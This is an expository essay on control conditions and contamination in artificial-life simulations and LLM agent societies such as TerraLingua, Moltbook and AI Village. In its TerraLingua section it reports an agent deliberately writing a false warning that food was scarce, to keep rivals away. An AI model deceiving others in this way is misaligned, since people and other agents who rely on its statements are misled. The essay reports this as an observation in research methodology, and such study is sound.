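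Yaeger and colleagues conclude that selection favoured more complexity until the agents had a workable way of life, then held it steady because most further changes were harmful. The normal runs alone could not have shown this, because random change also produced a curve that rose and levelled off. The result also depends on when one compares the runs, since selection appears to increase complexity at step 4,000 but to limit it at step 30,000. Even the later result might not last, because complexity in three of the ten normal runs rose again after step 20,000 and reached about the level of the passive runs.

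### Shadow drift and resetting

Geb's shadow worked much like Echo's, except that each child had two random parents. In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon pointed out a weakness in shadows that run for a long time. After many generations of selection, the genetic components in the real population are probably similar to one another, so a mutation in a successful component has a good chance of producing another successful one. The shadow's components, meanwhile, have drifted away from these. The two populations then differ in their genetic material as well as in whether selection operates, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of selection.

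Polyworld's passive runs have the same problem. By the end, random mutation had left about half the bits in their genomes on. These runs show fairly well what Polyworld would have become without selection. They test less directly whether selection was still acting on the real agents at step 30,000, because by then the passive agents were very different from the real ones.

Channon addressed this by replacing the shadow population with a copy of the real one every 1,000 steps. For the next 1,000 steps, selection continued in Geb while births and deaths in the shadow were random. At the end of each interval, a component gained a point if it survived only in Geb, lost a point if it survived only in the shadow, and kept the same score if it survived in both.

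If the interval is too short, nothing has time to disappear from the shadow, and if it is too long, the shadow drifts. Geb had about 97 births per step among at most 400 agents, so an interval of 1,000 steps allowed a lot of turnover. Channon confirmed that even long-lasting components often vanished from the shadow in that time.

The negative scores indicate how far a score can drift by chance. A component that does not affect survival should disappear from Geb and from the shadow equally often, so its score should drift as far below zero as above it. No score fell to −30 in twenty new runs, so Channon counted a component as useful only once its score reached +30.

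Resetting changed one of the results. With the original shadow, the persistence of the median component seemed to keep growing in both Geb and the shadow, and Channon couldn't tell whether selection contributed. With resets, this persistence kept growing in the typical run even after he subtracted the effect of chance. Five of the twenty runs didn't follow this pattern. In three, the population effectively died out, and in two, the only remaining species stopped reproducing.

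A reset shadow is a series of short branch runs with selection switched off, and researchers could use the same method with an agent society. At the end of each simulated day, they could copy the society, run the copy for a day in which agents can't see each other's new messages, and compare it with the original's next day. This would show what new messages contributed that day. It would not remove the effect of earlier messages, which agents in the copy would still remember.

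### A generic neutral model

Shadows are also laborious to build, because each must fit a particular system, and results from shadows that work differently are hard to compare. *A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity* (Rechtsteiner and Bedau, 1999) proposed a single model that could stand in for many of them. The model has five settings: population size, births per step, number of genes, number of variants of each gene, and the probability that a gene mutates. At each step, randomly chosen individuals produce children, which replace other randomly chosen individuals.

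If each of *l* genes mutates with probability *m*, the probability that a child has at least one mutation is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*l*.

At a mutation rate of 1 per cent per gene, the chance that at least one gene mutates is 3.9 per cent for a genotype with four genes and 13.1 per cent for one with fourteen. Rechtsteiner and Bedau used these two lengths to match two versions of Bugs, a simple world where agents search for food. The food lies along a strip in one version and fills a square block in the other. An agent's genes determine which of 120 possible jumps it makes in each kind of surroundings it can detect.

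The researchers made at least ten runs at each mutation rate. The generic model came close to the purpose-built shadows in both diversity and the average age of genotypes. In all of these neutral populations, doubling the mutation rate roughly halved the average age. Genotypes lasted longer in the real worlds, but their average age fell faster as the mutation rate increased. Over part of the range, doubling the rate cut the average age by a factor of about 4.6 in the strip world and 2.6 in the block world, though Rechtsteiner and Bedau call these data somewhat ambiguous.

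This is good evidence that one simple model can replace two purpose-built shadows, but both shadows came from versions of the same system. The model also assumes a constant population size and a fixed number of genes, so it fits Tierra poorly. Agent societies have no obvious equivalent of genes, so a general baseline for them would need other settings, such as how many messages each agent reads and how often it repeats something it has read.

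### TerraLingua's unreadable texts

*TerraLingua* gives a good example of a control condition in a society of language-model agents. Twenty agents start at random positions on a 50-by-50 grid, each with 50 units of energy. An agent loses one unit per step and regains energy by walking onto food. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. It can spend energy to produce a child, which inherits its personality traits with random changes. A run ends when all the agents are dead or after 3,000 steps.

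At each step, an agent chooses one action and may also send a message to nearby agents. It can move, give or steal energy, reproduce, or write a text that stays in the world after its author dies. Agents that come to the same cell can read, edit, take or destroy the text. Agents used these texts to record where food was, propose plans and issue commands. One agent wrote a false warning that food was scarce in the south, and its internal reasoning shows that it hoped to keep others away.

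The researchers ran eight conditions with five random seeds each. The table gives the results for six of them. Of the other two, one removed the personality traits and the other deducted ten units of energy for every new text.

| Condition | Difference from the core condition | Average length of a run, in steps | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | None | 1,671.4 | 5.31 |
| INERT | Agents can write texts but can't read them | 2,250.6 | 3.29 |
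| Long memory | Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755.2 | 2.84 |
| No motivation | The prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,589.8 | 2.33 |
| Creative | The prompt encourages creativity | 107.8 | 9.62 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 418.6 | 3.70 |

INERT is the closest of these to a neutral shadow, because agents still write but their texts have no influence. Agents in INERT each wrote 38 per cent fewer texts than agents in the core condition. In logs labelled by a language model, altruism, such as sharing energy, was high in every condition except INERT, where it fell to 0.31 instances per agent. Aggression was highest in INERT, at 0.12 instances per agent. *TerraLingua* concludes that shared texts support cooperation.

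Some of the other differences follow almost directly from the design. For example, agents in INERT rarely built on earlier texts because they couldn't read them. This confirms that the control worked, but we learn little about culture from it. The change in altruism is more informative, because an agent doesn't need a text to give away energy. Fewer pairs of agents interacted in INERT, but less contact alone probably doesn't explain the change, because stealing energy also requires a neighbour and aggression went up.

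The longer survival in INERT is harder to explain if texts promote cooperation and cooperation helps agents survive. The paper suggests that populations lasted longer because agents had less to process. The long-memory condition fits this explanation, since populations whose agents received more history died out much sooner. INERT therefore removes at least the information in the texts and the work of reading them. It probably also saves time, because an agent gets only one action per step and can't walk towards food while editing or collecting a text. Any of these differences could affect altruism as well as survival.

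Chance could also explain the difference in survival. The averages differ by 579 steps, or a total of 2,896 steps over the five worlds in each condition. A single world that reached the 3,000-step limit instead of dying out at about step 100 would produce the whole difference. Worlds in *TerraLingua* do die out that early, since the average creative world lasted only 108 steps. More runs of these two conditions would be more useful than a ninth condition.

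A better control would let agents read texts but replace each one with an unrelated text of the same length. The difference between the core condition and this control would show the effect of relevant information. The difference between this control and INERT would show the effect of having something to read and handle.

Replacing an ingredient in this way is often more informative than removing it, because the agent's workload stays about the same. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, which ran the same 50-agent world ten times, did this with memories and personas. The researchers gave saved copies of agents the accumulated memory of another agent, and across twenty pairs the recipients' behaviour moved about 60 per cent of the way towards the donors'. Swapping personas had almost as large an effect. Deleting the memories would have shown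 that agents need them, but not that memories carry much of what distinguishes one agent from another.

### Controls for agent societies

Experimenters can remove several other mechanisms from an agent society. Suppose that after a week most agents end their messages with the same slogan. They might have persuaded one another to use it, or the model might tend to write such slogans anyway. Four controls would help separate the possible explanations.

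| Control | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary agents | All influence from other agents | The model, the instructions and the amount of writing |
| Messages from another world | Replies to what the agent itself said or did | Realistic messages in the usual number and order |
| Shuffled senders | Knowledge of who said what | The content and timing of messages |
| Random choices | The model's judgement | The rules and physical limits of the world |

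#### Solitary agents

If agents working alone also adopt the slogan, then agents can adopt it without being persuaded by others. For the comparison to be fair, the solitary agents should produce as much text as the social ones, because a language model's own earlier writing influences what it writes next.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) used this control in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. Each of their worlds had eight agents running on the same model with identical instructions. Half received a private document giving one view of a budget problem, and half received a document with another view. The agents then discussed the problem in pairs for 30 rounds. They took a ten-question personality test, unrelated to budgets, before and after the discussions, and the researchers added up the changes in their five trait scores.

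In one control, agents received the documents but had no discussions. In another, solitary agents made as many calls to the model as the social agents, but used them to think privately about the budget. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with a second budget problem.

| Comparison | Difference in change, community grants | Difference in change, worker retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion minus documents only | 0.917 (*p* = 0.0008) | 0.912 (*p* = 0.004) |
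| Solitary thinking minus documents only | 0.688 (*p* = 0.016) | 0.713 (*p* = 0.008) |
| Discussion minus solitary thinking | 0.230 (*p* = 0.14) | 0.200 (*p* = 0.39) |

Agents who talked to others between the tests changed considerably more than agents who did nothing, but about three quarters of this extra change also appeared in agents who never met anyone. The remaining difference could be due to chance, although a comparison of eight worlds with discussion and five without could easily miss a modest effect. The paper's title attributes the change to social interaction, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports. A more cautious conclusion is that a long period of writing changes a model's answers, and that talking to others may change them further.

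Zheng and colleagues also argue that researchers should treat each interacting population as one replicate. This is good advice for the reasons given earlier, but these comparisons measure how far agents moved, not whether agents in the same world moved together.

In a related control, a single agent is given a summary of what others supposedly did, such as "10 others chose A". *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a set of standards for simulated societies, criticises studies that use this design as evidence of herd behaviour, because the agent isn't interacting with anyone. The design is still useful as a control, because if the agent follows an invented majority as often as it follows real neighbours, a report about other agents is enough to produce the herd behaviour.

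#### Messages from another world

In this control, each agent receives messages from agents in a different run, and none of them receive its replies. Influence goes only one way, as with Echo's shadow. If the slogan is common in the other run and the agent picks it up, agents can acquire it just by reading. If the slogan spreads only when agents can answer each other, something about the exchange, such as agreement or praise, must matter.

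The main difficulty is that the messages will not fit the recipient's conversation. An agent may receive an answer to a question it never asked, and its confusion could affect the result. Taking messages from a replicate with the same personas at the same point in the run would help, especially early on, before the two histories have diverged far. Researchers could also deliver only the other world's public announcements, which depend less on what the recipient has just said.

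#### Shuffled senders

Researchers can test whether it matters who uses the slogan by delivering every message on time but under another agent's name. Agents then cannot form accurate reputations or keep track of friends and enemies. The names inside the messages have to change as well. An early text in *TerraLingua* begins by greeting "being18" and introducing its author as "being16", so readers could still identify the author if only the sender's label changed.

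Researchers can also shuffle the records after a run, which takes much less computing than running a control world. In *Reproducible Social Structure*, agents chose whom to talk to, and some pairs stayed in contact for at least seven hours in a row. Many of the same pairs formed in several of the ten worlds. Because two very sociable agents would often pair up by chance, the researchers compared the results with random pairings that preserved each agent's number of lasting partners. The same pairs recurred more often in the actual runs than in the random pairings.

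This is better evidence than recurrence alone, because it rules out differences in sociability as the whole explanation. The result held only in the main set-up, not with other models or other collections of personas. Shuffling records can show that particular pairs recur more than expected. To find out what would have happened if the agents hadn't known who was speaking, researchers would have to shuffle the names during the run.

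#### Agents that choose at random

The last control replaces the language model with a program that chooses at random from the available actions. If random agents produce the same pattern, the rules of the world are enough to explain it. This would be a useful baseline for counts of theft or generosity, which depend partly on how often agents meet and which actions are available to them.

Completely random agents might starve within a few steps, which would make the comparison uninformative. A researcher can avoid this by copying more from the real run. For example, the control agents could take each type of action as often as the real agents did, but choose their targets at random. If the real agents steal mainly from those who stole from them and the control agents don't, the difference is evidence of retaliation.

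The slogan needs a control closer to Echo's shadow. Whenever a real agent reuses a phrase, a shadow agent would copy a phrase chosen at random from the messages it had recently received. New phrases would enter the shadow as often as they enter the real society. A phrase may well become dominant in the shadow too, just as one genotype can take over without any advantage. There would be reason to think that the agents prefer the slogans in the real society only if those slogans spread faster or last longer than the ones in the shadow.

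## People acting inside the world

The controls described so far work only if nobody but the agents acts in the world. Contamination is any influence from outside the mechanism under study that could produce the observed behaviour. In a laboratory it is usually a stray cell, while in an agent society it may be a person who tells an agent what to post. Microbiologists can't rule out stray cells in an experiment that lasts for decades, so they design the experiment so that any contamination can be detected.

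### Red and white bacteria

*Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation* describes how Lenski's laboratory founded six of its twelve *E. coli* populations with a strain that cannot use the sugar arabinose and the other six with a mutant of that strain that can. On plates that contain arabinose and a dye, the original strain forms red colonies and the mutant forms white ones. The researchers handle red and white populations alternately, so if a drop from one flask gets into the next, colonies of the wrong colour appear on the plate.

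The marker must not affect how the populations evolve. According to *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, neither colour has an advantage under the conditions of the experiment. The marker cannot reveal a stray cell that enters a population of the same colour. A stray cell from a random one of the other eleven populations would have a different colour only six times in eleven. Alternating the colours helps because cross-contamination is most likely between flasks handled one after the other, and those always differ in colour.

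*High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* describes a further check, a plate with 24 populations in a checkerboard pattern and only sterile medium in the wells between them. If anything grew in one of those wells, the researchers went back to the previous day's plate and repeated the transfer.

These methods work because the researchers decided beforehand how they would recognise a contaminant. Agent societies could have similar markers. Two parallel worlds could use different names for money, say "shells" and "beads", so that an agent in the first world who mentioned beads would reveal a leak between them. The names might influence a language model, so the worlds should swap them in half of the replicates. An account with no agent behind it could serve as the empty well. If a post ever appeared from that account, somebody must have found a way to write under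 agents' names.

### How people could act on Moltbook

Moltbook had no such safeguards. The site, modelled on the discussion forum Reddit, opened in late January 2026 with the rule that people could watch but only AI agents could post. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) reports that it had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains how agents post on Moltbook. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on the owner's computer. The owner installs an instruction file from Moltbook, which has the agent add the site to its "heartbeat", a timer that wakes it at regular intervals. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. It reads the feed, may comment or write a post, and then goes idle until the next heartbeat. To register an agent, the owner confirms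 it by email and with a post on X.

Within days, agents were discussing their own consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and apparently inventing a secret language. They also had a religion called Crustafarianism, with a lobster god named Lorb and a doctrine that compared consciousness to moulting. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) conclude that agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days.

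People could influence what appeared on the site in several ways. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes configuration files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules in advance. People could also tell an agent to post something immediately. Anyone with an account's access key, which is a password for programs, could post under that account without using a language model.

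For a few days, strangers could also get those keys. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected, with about 1.5 million keys in it. The database also showed that only about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots. Some led to human marketing accounts, and others showed posts that did not exist on the site.

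A post by a person on Moltbook looked exactly like a post by an agent, under the same kind of name and in the same feed, so it couldn't be spotted the way a white colony can be on a red plate. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) therefore presents its findings as patterns on the platform, not as clean evidence about independent agents.

### Ning Li's timing method

Since Moltbook had no marker for human influence, Li looked for a natural one in the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat wakes on a schedule, which Li gives as every four hours or more. People can prompt their agents at any time, so the resulting posts should make the timing less regular.

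The method has four steps:

1. Take every account with at least five posts and list the gaps between them. Leave out comments, because an agent may reply at once when someone mentions it.
2. Remove gaps shorter than one second, which are probably duplicate submissions.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps, a measure of how much they vary, by their mean. The result is the coefficient of variation.
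4. Classify the account as autonomous if the coefficient is below 0.5, as human-influenced if it is above 1, and as ambiguous in between.

Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an agent that posts hourly with one that posts daily. As an example, suppose two agents each write five posts in 16 hours:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between posts, in hours | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 13 |
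| Mean gap | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 5.2 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Classification | Autonomous | Human-influenced |

Agent B's pattern is what one would expect if the owner spent an evening prompting it and then went to bed.

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 accounts over 14 days. Only 9,838 accounts (17.6 per cent) had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 15.3 per cent counted as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as ambiguous. The method classified 2.7 per cent of all accounts as autonomous and 9.6 per cent as human-influenced.

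Li then used keyword lists to search for the first appearance of six stories that had attracted attention. A security breach had taken the site offline, and its restart in early February reset every access key. Li reasoned that stories that depended on people would become rarer after the restart.

| Story | Timing of the first author | Drop in frequency after the restart | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
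| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Manifestos against humanity | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

Li concludes that the famous stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". This may well be true, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Li emphasises that none of the stories began with a clearly autonomous account. However, only four of the first authors were classified. Since 84.7 per cent of all classified accounts were not clearly autonomous, four chosen at random would include no clearly autonomous account about half the time.

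The drop in frequency doesn't distinguish human prompting from other causes either. The phrase "my human" declined more than Crustafarianism did, yet Li attributes the phrase to Moltbook's own instruction file and its decline to a disruption of the platform's suggestions. Any early fashion would also have become rarer as new agents arrived and wrote about other things.

The keyword search is also a problem, because the keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers the post too sophisticated to have been written without careful human input, but a language model can easily write such a post. The same is true of the founding announcement of Crustafarianism, which included the line "63 Prophet seats remain".

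### Irregular agents and regular people

How much does timing reveal about who is behind a post? Consider an agent that nobody touches. It wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability *q*, depending on whether it finds anything to say. Its gaps are then multiples of four hours, and their coefficient of variation is

√(1 − *q*).

If an agent posts half the times it wakes, its coefficient is 0.71 and its account is classed as ambiguous. To be classed as autonomous, it must post more than three out of every four times it wakes. Skipping posts at random would not push the coefficient above 1 in the long run, so it doesn't explain the accounts classed as human-influenced. Their owners may have prompted them, but there are other possible explanations.

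One possible source of error is the shutdown itself. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, except during a 44-hour shutdown, would have a coefficient of 1.02 and count as human-influenced. Li's method removes gaps under one second, but its description does not mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown. If that gap stayed in the data, the method would have misclassified some of the most regular agents on the site.

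Another is a change in the heartbeat. *Form Without Function* shows from archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files that on 5 February the site began telling agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. This change fell within Li's two weeks. An agent that followed the instructions by posting every four hours for two days and then every half hour for two days would have a coefficient of 1.24.

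The most direct test comes from the same paper, which examined the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of a 40-day period. It classified 99 of them as irregular, with coefficients well above 0.7. The typical gap between their actions was under four minutes, and for the busiest account, with 58,995 actions, it was 0.012 seconds, which is faster than anyone can type. The accounts were irregular because their programs worked in bursts with pauses in between. The test shows that irregular timing can come from a machine, but it does not give an error rate for Li's method, because it counted comments as well as posts and covered only extremely active accounts.

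The opposite error, in which an account run by a person looks autonomous, is easier to imagine. An owner could write an advertisement and have a program post it every four hours. Li acknowledges that operators could schedule their prompts but argues that they would lose flexibility. But somebody who wants to promote a cryptocurrency around the clock needs little flexibility.

Li's main support for the method comes from the first six hours after the restart, when 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this to mean that agents with attentive owners came back first. But the 36.9 per cent does not match the 54.8 per cent reported elsewhere in the paper, and Li writes in another passage that regular agents resumed before human operators did. The dates given for the shutdown are also about 68 hours apart, not 44, and the data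 include 101 comments from 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

Even if all these figures were correct, a quick return would show only that someone had reconnected the agent, not who decided what it wrote next.

Timing is much better at revealing that several accounts have the same operator. Four accounts produced 131,399 comments, 32.4 per cent of those in Li's initial data. When more than one of them commented on a post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and nearly all their activity fell on a single day. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar flood from one agent, which published 4,535 near-identical posts less than ten seconds apart. Independent agents are very unlikely to behave like this by chance.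 A researcher who counts each account as a separate participant would therefore be badly misled, whether or not a person wrote any of the comments.

### Standing instructions

A person can also influence an agent without intervening during the run. If an owner writes "you are the prophet of a new religion" into the configuration file and then leaves the agent alone, the agent will wake and preach on schedule and pass the timing test, even though its religion came from the owner.

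Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that a better detector can't solve this problem. For any post that an agent writes on its own, some private instruction could have produced the same text at the same time in the same forum, so an observer who sees only the post can't tell which happened. They make an exception when an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write a prompt. Such a response is more likely to be the agent's own, though a slow response proves nothing either way.

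The argument rules out certainty, but an observer may still be able to judge which explanation is more probable. Few owners would bother to tell an agent to write one particular sentence about the weather. They are far more likely to order it to promote a coin or proclaim a religion, since such posts bring money or attention. The doubt is therefore greatest about the stories that made Moltbook famous. The exception for fast responses is also weaker than it seems, because an owner can give an agent an opinion in advance and tell it to comment on any news that comes up.

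Moltbook could have settled many of these cases by publishing the configuration files. In a laboratory, the researcher writes those files, so the question becomes whether the files already include instructions to produce the behaviour.

### Was there a society?

Studies of Moltbook have reached very different conclusions from much the same material. Zhang and colleagues examined 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents over nine days. As evidence of governance and economies, they counted keywords, finding 99,952 mentions of governance and 99,379 of the economy. These counts show what the agents wrote about, but not whether anyone obeyed the constitutions they mentioned. The forum for the well-known Crustafarian religion had 51 subscribers and 153 posts, about 0.1 per cent of all posts.

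Zhang and colleagues themselves call the social life an illusion. Among pairs of agents that interacted, only 4.1 per cent did so in both directions, and 13.7 per cent of agents showed signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate posts. Activity also peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which Zhang and colleagues take as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively. The peak could also occur because owners switch off their computers at night, which would stop an OpenClaw agent even if nobody had been prompting it.

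De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, take a more favourable view. In over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, they found many of the statistical regularities of human forums. For example, a few agents and posts received most of the attention, and interest in a post faded over time. Unlike on human forums, upvotes grew more slowly than the size of a discussion. These patterns are weak evidence of a society, because the spam accounts contributed to the unequal activity, and very unequal popularity can arise simply because a site shows its users what is already popular.

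Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked more directly whether agents influenced one another in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* Their data included about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments from nearly 39,000 active authors, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*. The researchers ran several tests and represented the meaning of each post as a list of numbers so that a program could measure how similar two posts were.

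Li, Li and Zhou tested whether agents learn from votes. They took an agent's posts in groups of, for example, ten, and checked whether the next group was closer to the most popular posts than to the least popular ones. The results were almost the same when they shuffled the scores. They also compared about 20 posts before and after an agent commented on somebody else's post. On average, the agent's writing moved no closer to the post it had commented on, and the result was much the same for a random post from the same day. They call this "interaction without influence".

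These controls make the paper more convincing than a count of keywords would. But both tests measure a general shift in what an agent writes about, so they could miss a single slogan or false belief adopted from a neighbour, which might barely change the average of 20 posts. The result may also depend on memory, since an agent that forgets its scores can't learn from them. Li, Li and Zhou list memory as a feature of Moltbook's agents, while *Form Without Function* describes agents with no persistent memory between sessions. If the agents had no such memory, the result might not apply to agents with better memories.

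Some evidence also suggests that mentions of technical capabilities spread between agents. *Behind the Prompt* tracked these mentions in 370,737 posts and compared their timing with 1,000 random shuffles. Mentions of tools that can be used for good or harm, such as automated trading, clustered in time far more than expected by chance. Mentions of risky techniques, such as software exploits, did not. Agents may have picked up the mentions of dual-use tools from each other, or many owners may have given similar instructions in the same week. The researchers say they can't fully separate these explanations without an experiment.

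*Form Without Function* covers 40 days, the longest period among these studies, with 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments. In 85.6 per cent of the discussions, no comment received a reply, and 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to comment under their own posts. Interaction went both ways in 3.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms.

The paper traces much of this to the site's operators, who were also acting inside the world. The checklist did not tell agents to look for replies to their posts until about 1 March. When the operators limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of first-day actions dropped from 32.9 to 4.0. After they rewrote the checklist and told agents not to post merely because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48 per cent. No parallel site kept the old rules for comparison, so other events may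 have contributed. But these interventions have known dates and public text, which makes them far easier to study than an owner's private prompt.

The agents wrote a lot about institutions but showed little sign of changing one another's general direction. Neither finding shows what the same agents would have done without their owners.

### Visitors in the AI Village

The AI Village is a smaller society with a much clearer boundary between people and agents. *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026) describes agents that pursue long projects together, such as organising a park cleanup or competing to sell merchandise. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, and they coordinate in a group chat. They work for four hours every weekday, and researchers can download more than a year of records.

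From April to August 2025, anyone watching AI Village could write in the chat, and "chaos ensued", according to the project's blog. Visitors helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. Such help makes agents look more capable than they are, and trolling makes them look more erratic.

The organisers now mostly avoid intervening. They write to the agents when they have to pause the Village for repairs, or when agents are confused about something the organisers forgot to explain. They sometimes step in when agents have drifted far from their goal, but often wait to see what happens. If the organisers correct some of the worst cases, counts of how often agents permanently abandon a goal will be too low.

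Researchers can find those cases because the organisers' messages appear in the chat. But unlike the arabinose marker, the label on these messages isn't neutral, because the agents can read it too. They may obey a message from a person when they would have ignored the same words from another agent. A closer equivalent of the marker would be a record of each message's origin that researchers can see and agents can't. It would still miss some human influence, since agents with internet access can read websites and exchange emails with people outside the Village.

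The months with open chat are therefore poor evidence of what agents do on their own, but they are useful for studying how agents treat strangers. Restarting the simulation from just before a visitor sent an agent on a quest, and running it with and without the visitor's message, would show how much one remark from a stranger can change.

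## Outcomes already present in the prompt or the training data

Contamination can also occur before a run begins, when an experimenter writes the outcome into the starting state or a language model has learned from its training text how similar scenarios usually turn out. Artificial life researchers faced a simpler version of this problem when deciding whether to start a digital world with a working organism.

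### Hand-written and random starts

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written ancestor that copies itself, so they can show what happens once self-replication exists but not that it arises by itself. Tierra's parasites count as a product of the run because the ancestor copied itself without using another program's code.

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random programs to study how replication begins. Their usual "soup" holds 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. The programs use a variant of Brainfuck, a language with very few commands. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, and two of those copy a byte from one place to another. In each round, the software joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as a single program and then separates the halves. A program can overwrite itself or its partner, but nothing rewards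 it for doing so. In about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

Starting from random programs can support a claim about how replicators originate, but starting from a hand-written replicator cannot. The team also tried SUBLEQ, a programming language with only one instruction. When they added a hand-written replicator to the SUBLEQ soup, its copies often took over quickly, but random programs never produced a replicator in billions of executions. The hand-written start alone would have shown that replicators can thrive in this soup, but not whether they would ever appear there without being added.

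Even a random start includes choices by the designer. The researchers added copying instructions to the Brainfuck variant, so their result concerns how these instructions come together into a program that copies itself, not where copying comes from.

### Tracer tokens

To find out where a replicator came from, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues borrowed an idea from biology, where researchers follow a radioactive atom through an organism. They attached a hidden label, or tracer token, to every character in the soup:

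1. Each character gets a unique token at the start, recording the round, its position and its original value. A character that appears later by mutation gets a new token.
2. When a program copies a character, the token goes with it and replaces the token of whatever the copy overwrites.
3. When a program adds one to a character or subtracts one, only the recorded value changes, so the token still shows where the character came from.

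A soup begins with about 8.4 million different tokens. If no replicator spreads, accidental copying slowly reduces the number to about three million, where new mutations balance the losses. If a replicator spreads, the number drops suddenly, and copies of a few tokens fill the soup. In one run, the researchers traced these tokens to a single program at about round 2,355 and could see which pieces of other programs had combined in it.

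This is excellent evidence about one history, but it does not show that replicators generally need such encounters. To test whether they do, the researchers compared four groups of 1,000 runs.

| Start | Rounds | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random programs and one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |
| Random programs | 16,000 | About 40% |
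| Random programs, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |

In experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, self-replicating programs rarely took over early, so few can have been present at the start. They took over just as often without mutation. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

Two years later, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team with some of the same members, revised this explanation in *BFF*. They pointed out that the earlier experiments had measured when replicators took over, not when they first appeared. They built a detector that runs a program next to random bytes, runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and continues for five generations to see whether the program survives. They then counted how many programs they had to test before finding the first replicator.

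| Source of the programs | Average number tested |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same mix, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Random sampling can find replicators faster than interaction does. This agrees with earlier work by Koza. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how he found self-replicating programs in Lisp by random search. Replicators still needed interaction to spread. When Knierim and colleagues stopped programs from building on earlier copies, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

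The revision depends on how the random bytes are chosen. Interaction was about six times faster than sampling in which every byte was equally likely. The fastest mixes contained many instructions and the number 64, which helps a program find the start of its neighbour. Researchers chose these mixes knowing what a replicator needs, so they are a mild form of seeding. The comparison also changes if random mutation is slow. When one byte in a hundred mutated at each step, which is near the rate at which interaction changes the soup, mutation required 440 million programs with equally likely bytes and 990,000 with the best mix.

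The tracer's account of the original run is still correct, but the general explanation changed because someone ran a control without interaction.

### Planted goals

Agent societies have no equivalent of the random soup, because an untrained language model produces gibberish. Every society starts with trained agents, and the experimenter usually gives them roles or plans as well. The useful distinction is between what the experimenter supplied and what the agents did with it.

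An early and influential example is the town of Smallville in *Generative Agents* (2023). The user describes each agent in a short paragraph, and the software splits the paragraph into the agent's first memories. The researchers gave one agent, the café owner Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, twelve other agents heard about the party, and five of the twelve she invited attended.

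A person therefore supplied the idea of the party, but the guests' instructions did not tell them to spread the news. To attend, an agent had to hear about the party, remember it, plan for it and go to the right place at the right time. This is evidence that the agents coordinated around the goal they were given.

The experiment has no comparison town in which Isabella did not intend to hold a Valentine's party. The simulation took place on 13 and 14 February, so a language model might well have produced one anyway. The researchers tested agents without some or all of their memory, but only in interviews after the simulation. They chose not to rerun the town for each version because the histories would have diverged. The interviews show that memory makes an agent's answers more believable, but not how many guests would have come to the party if the agents had been without memory.

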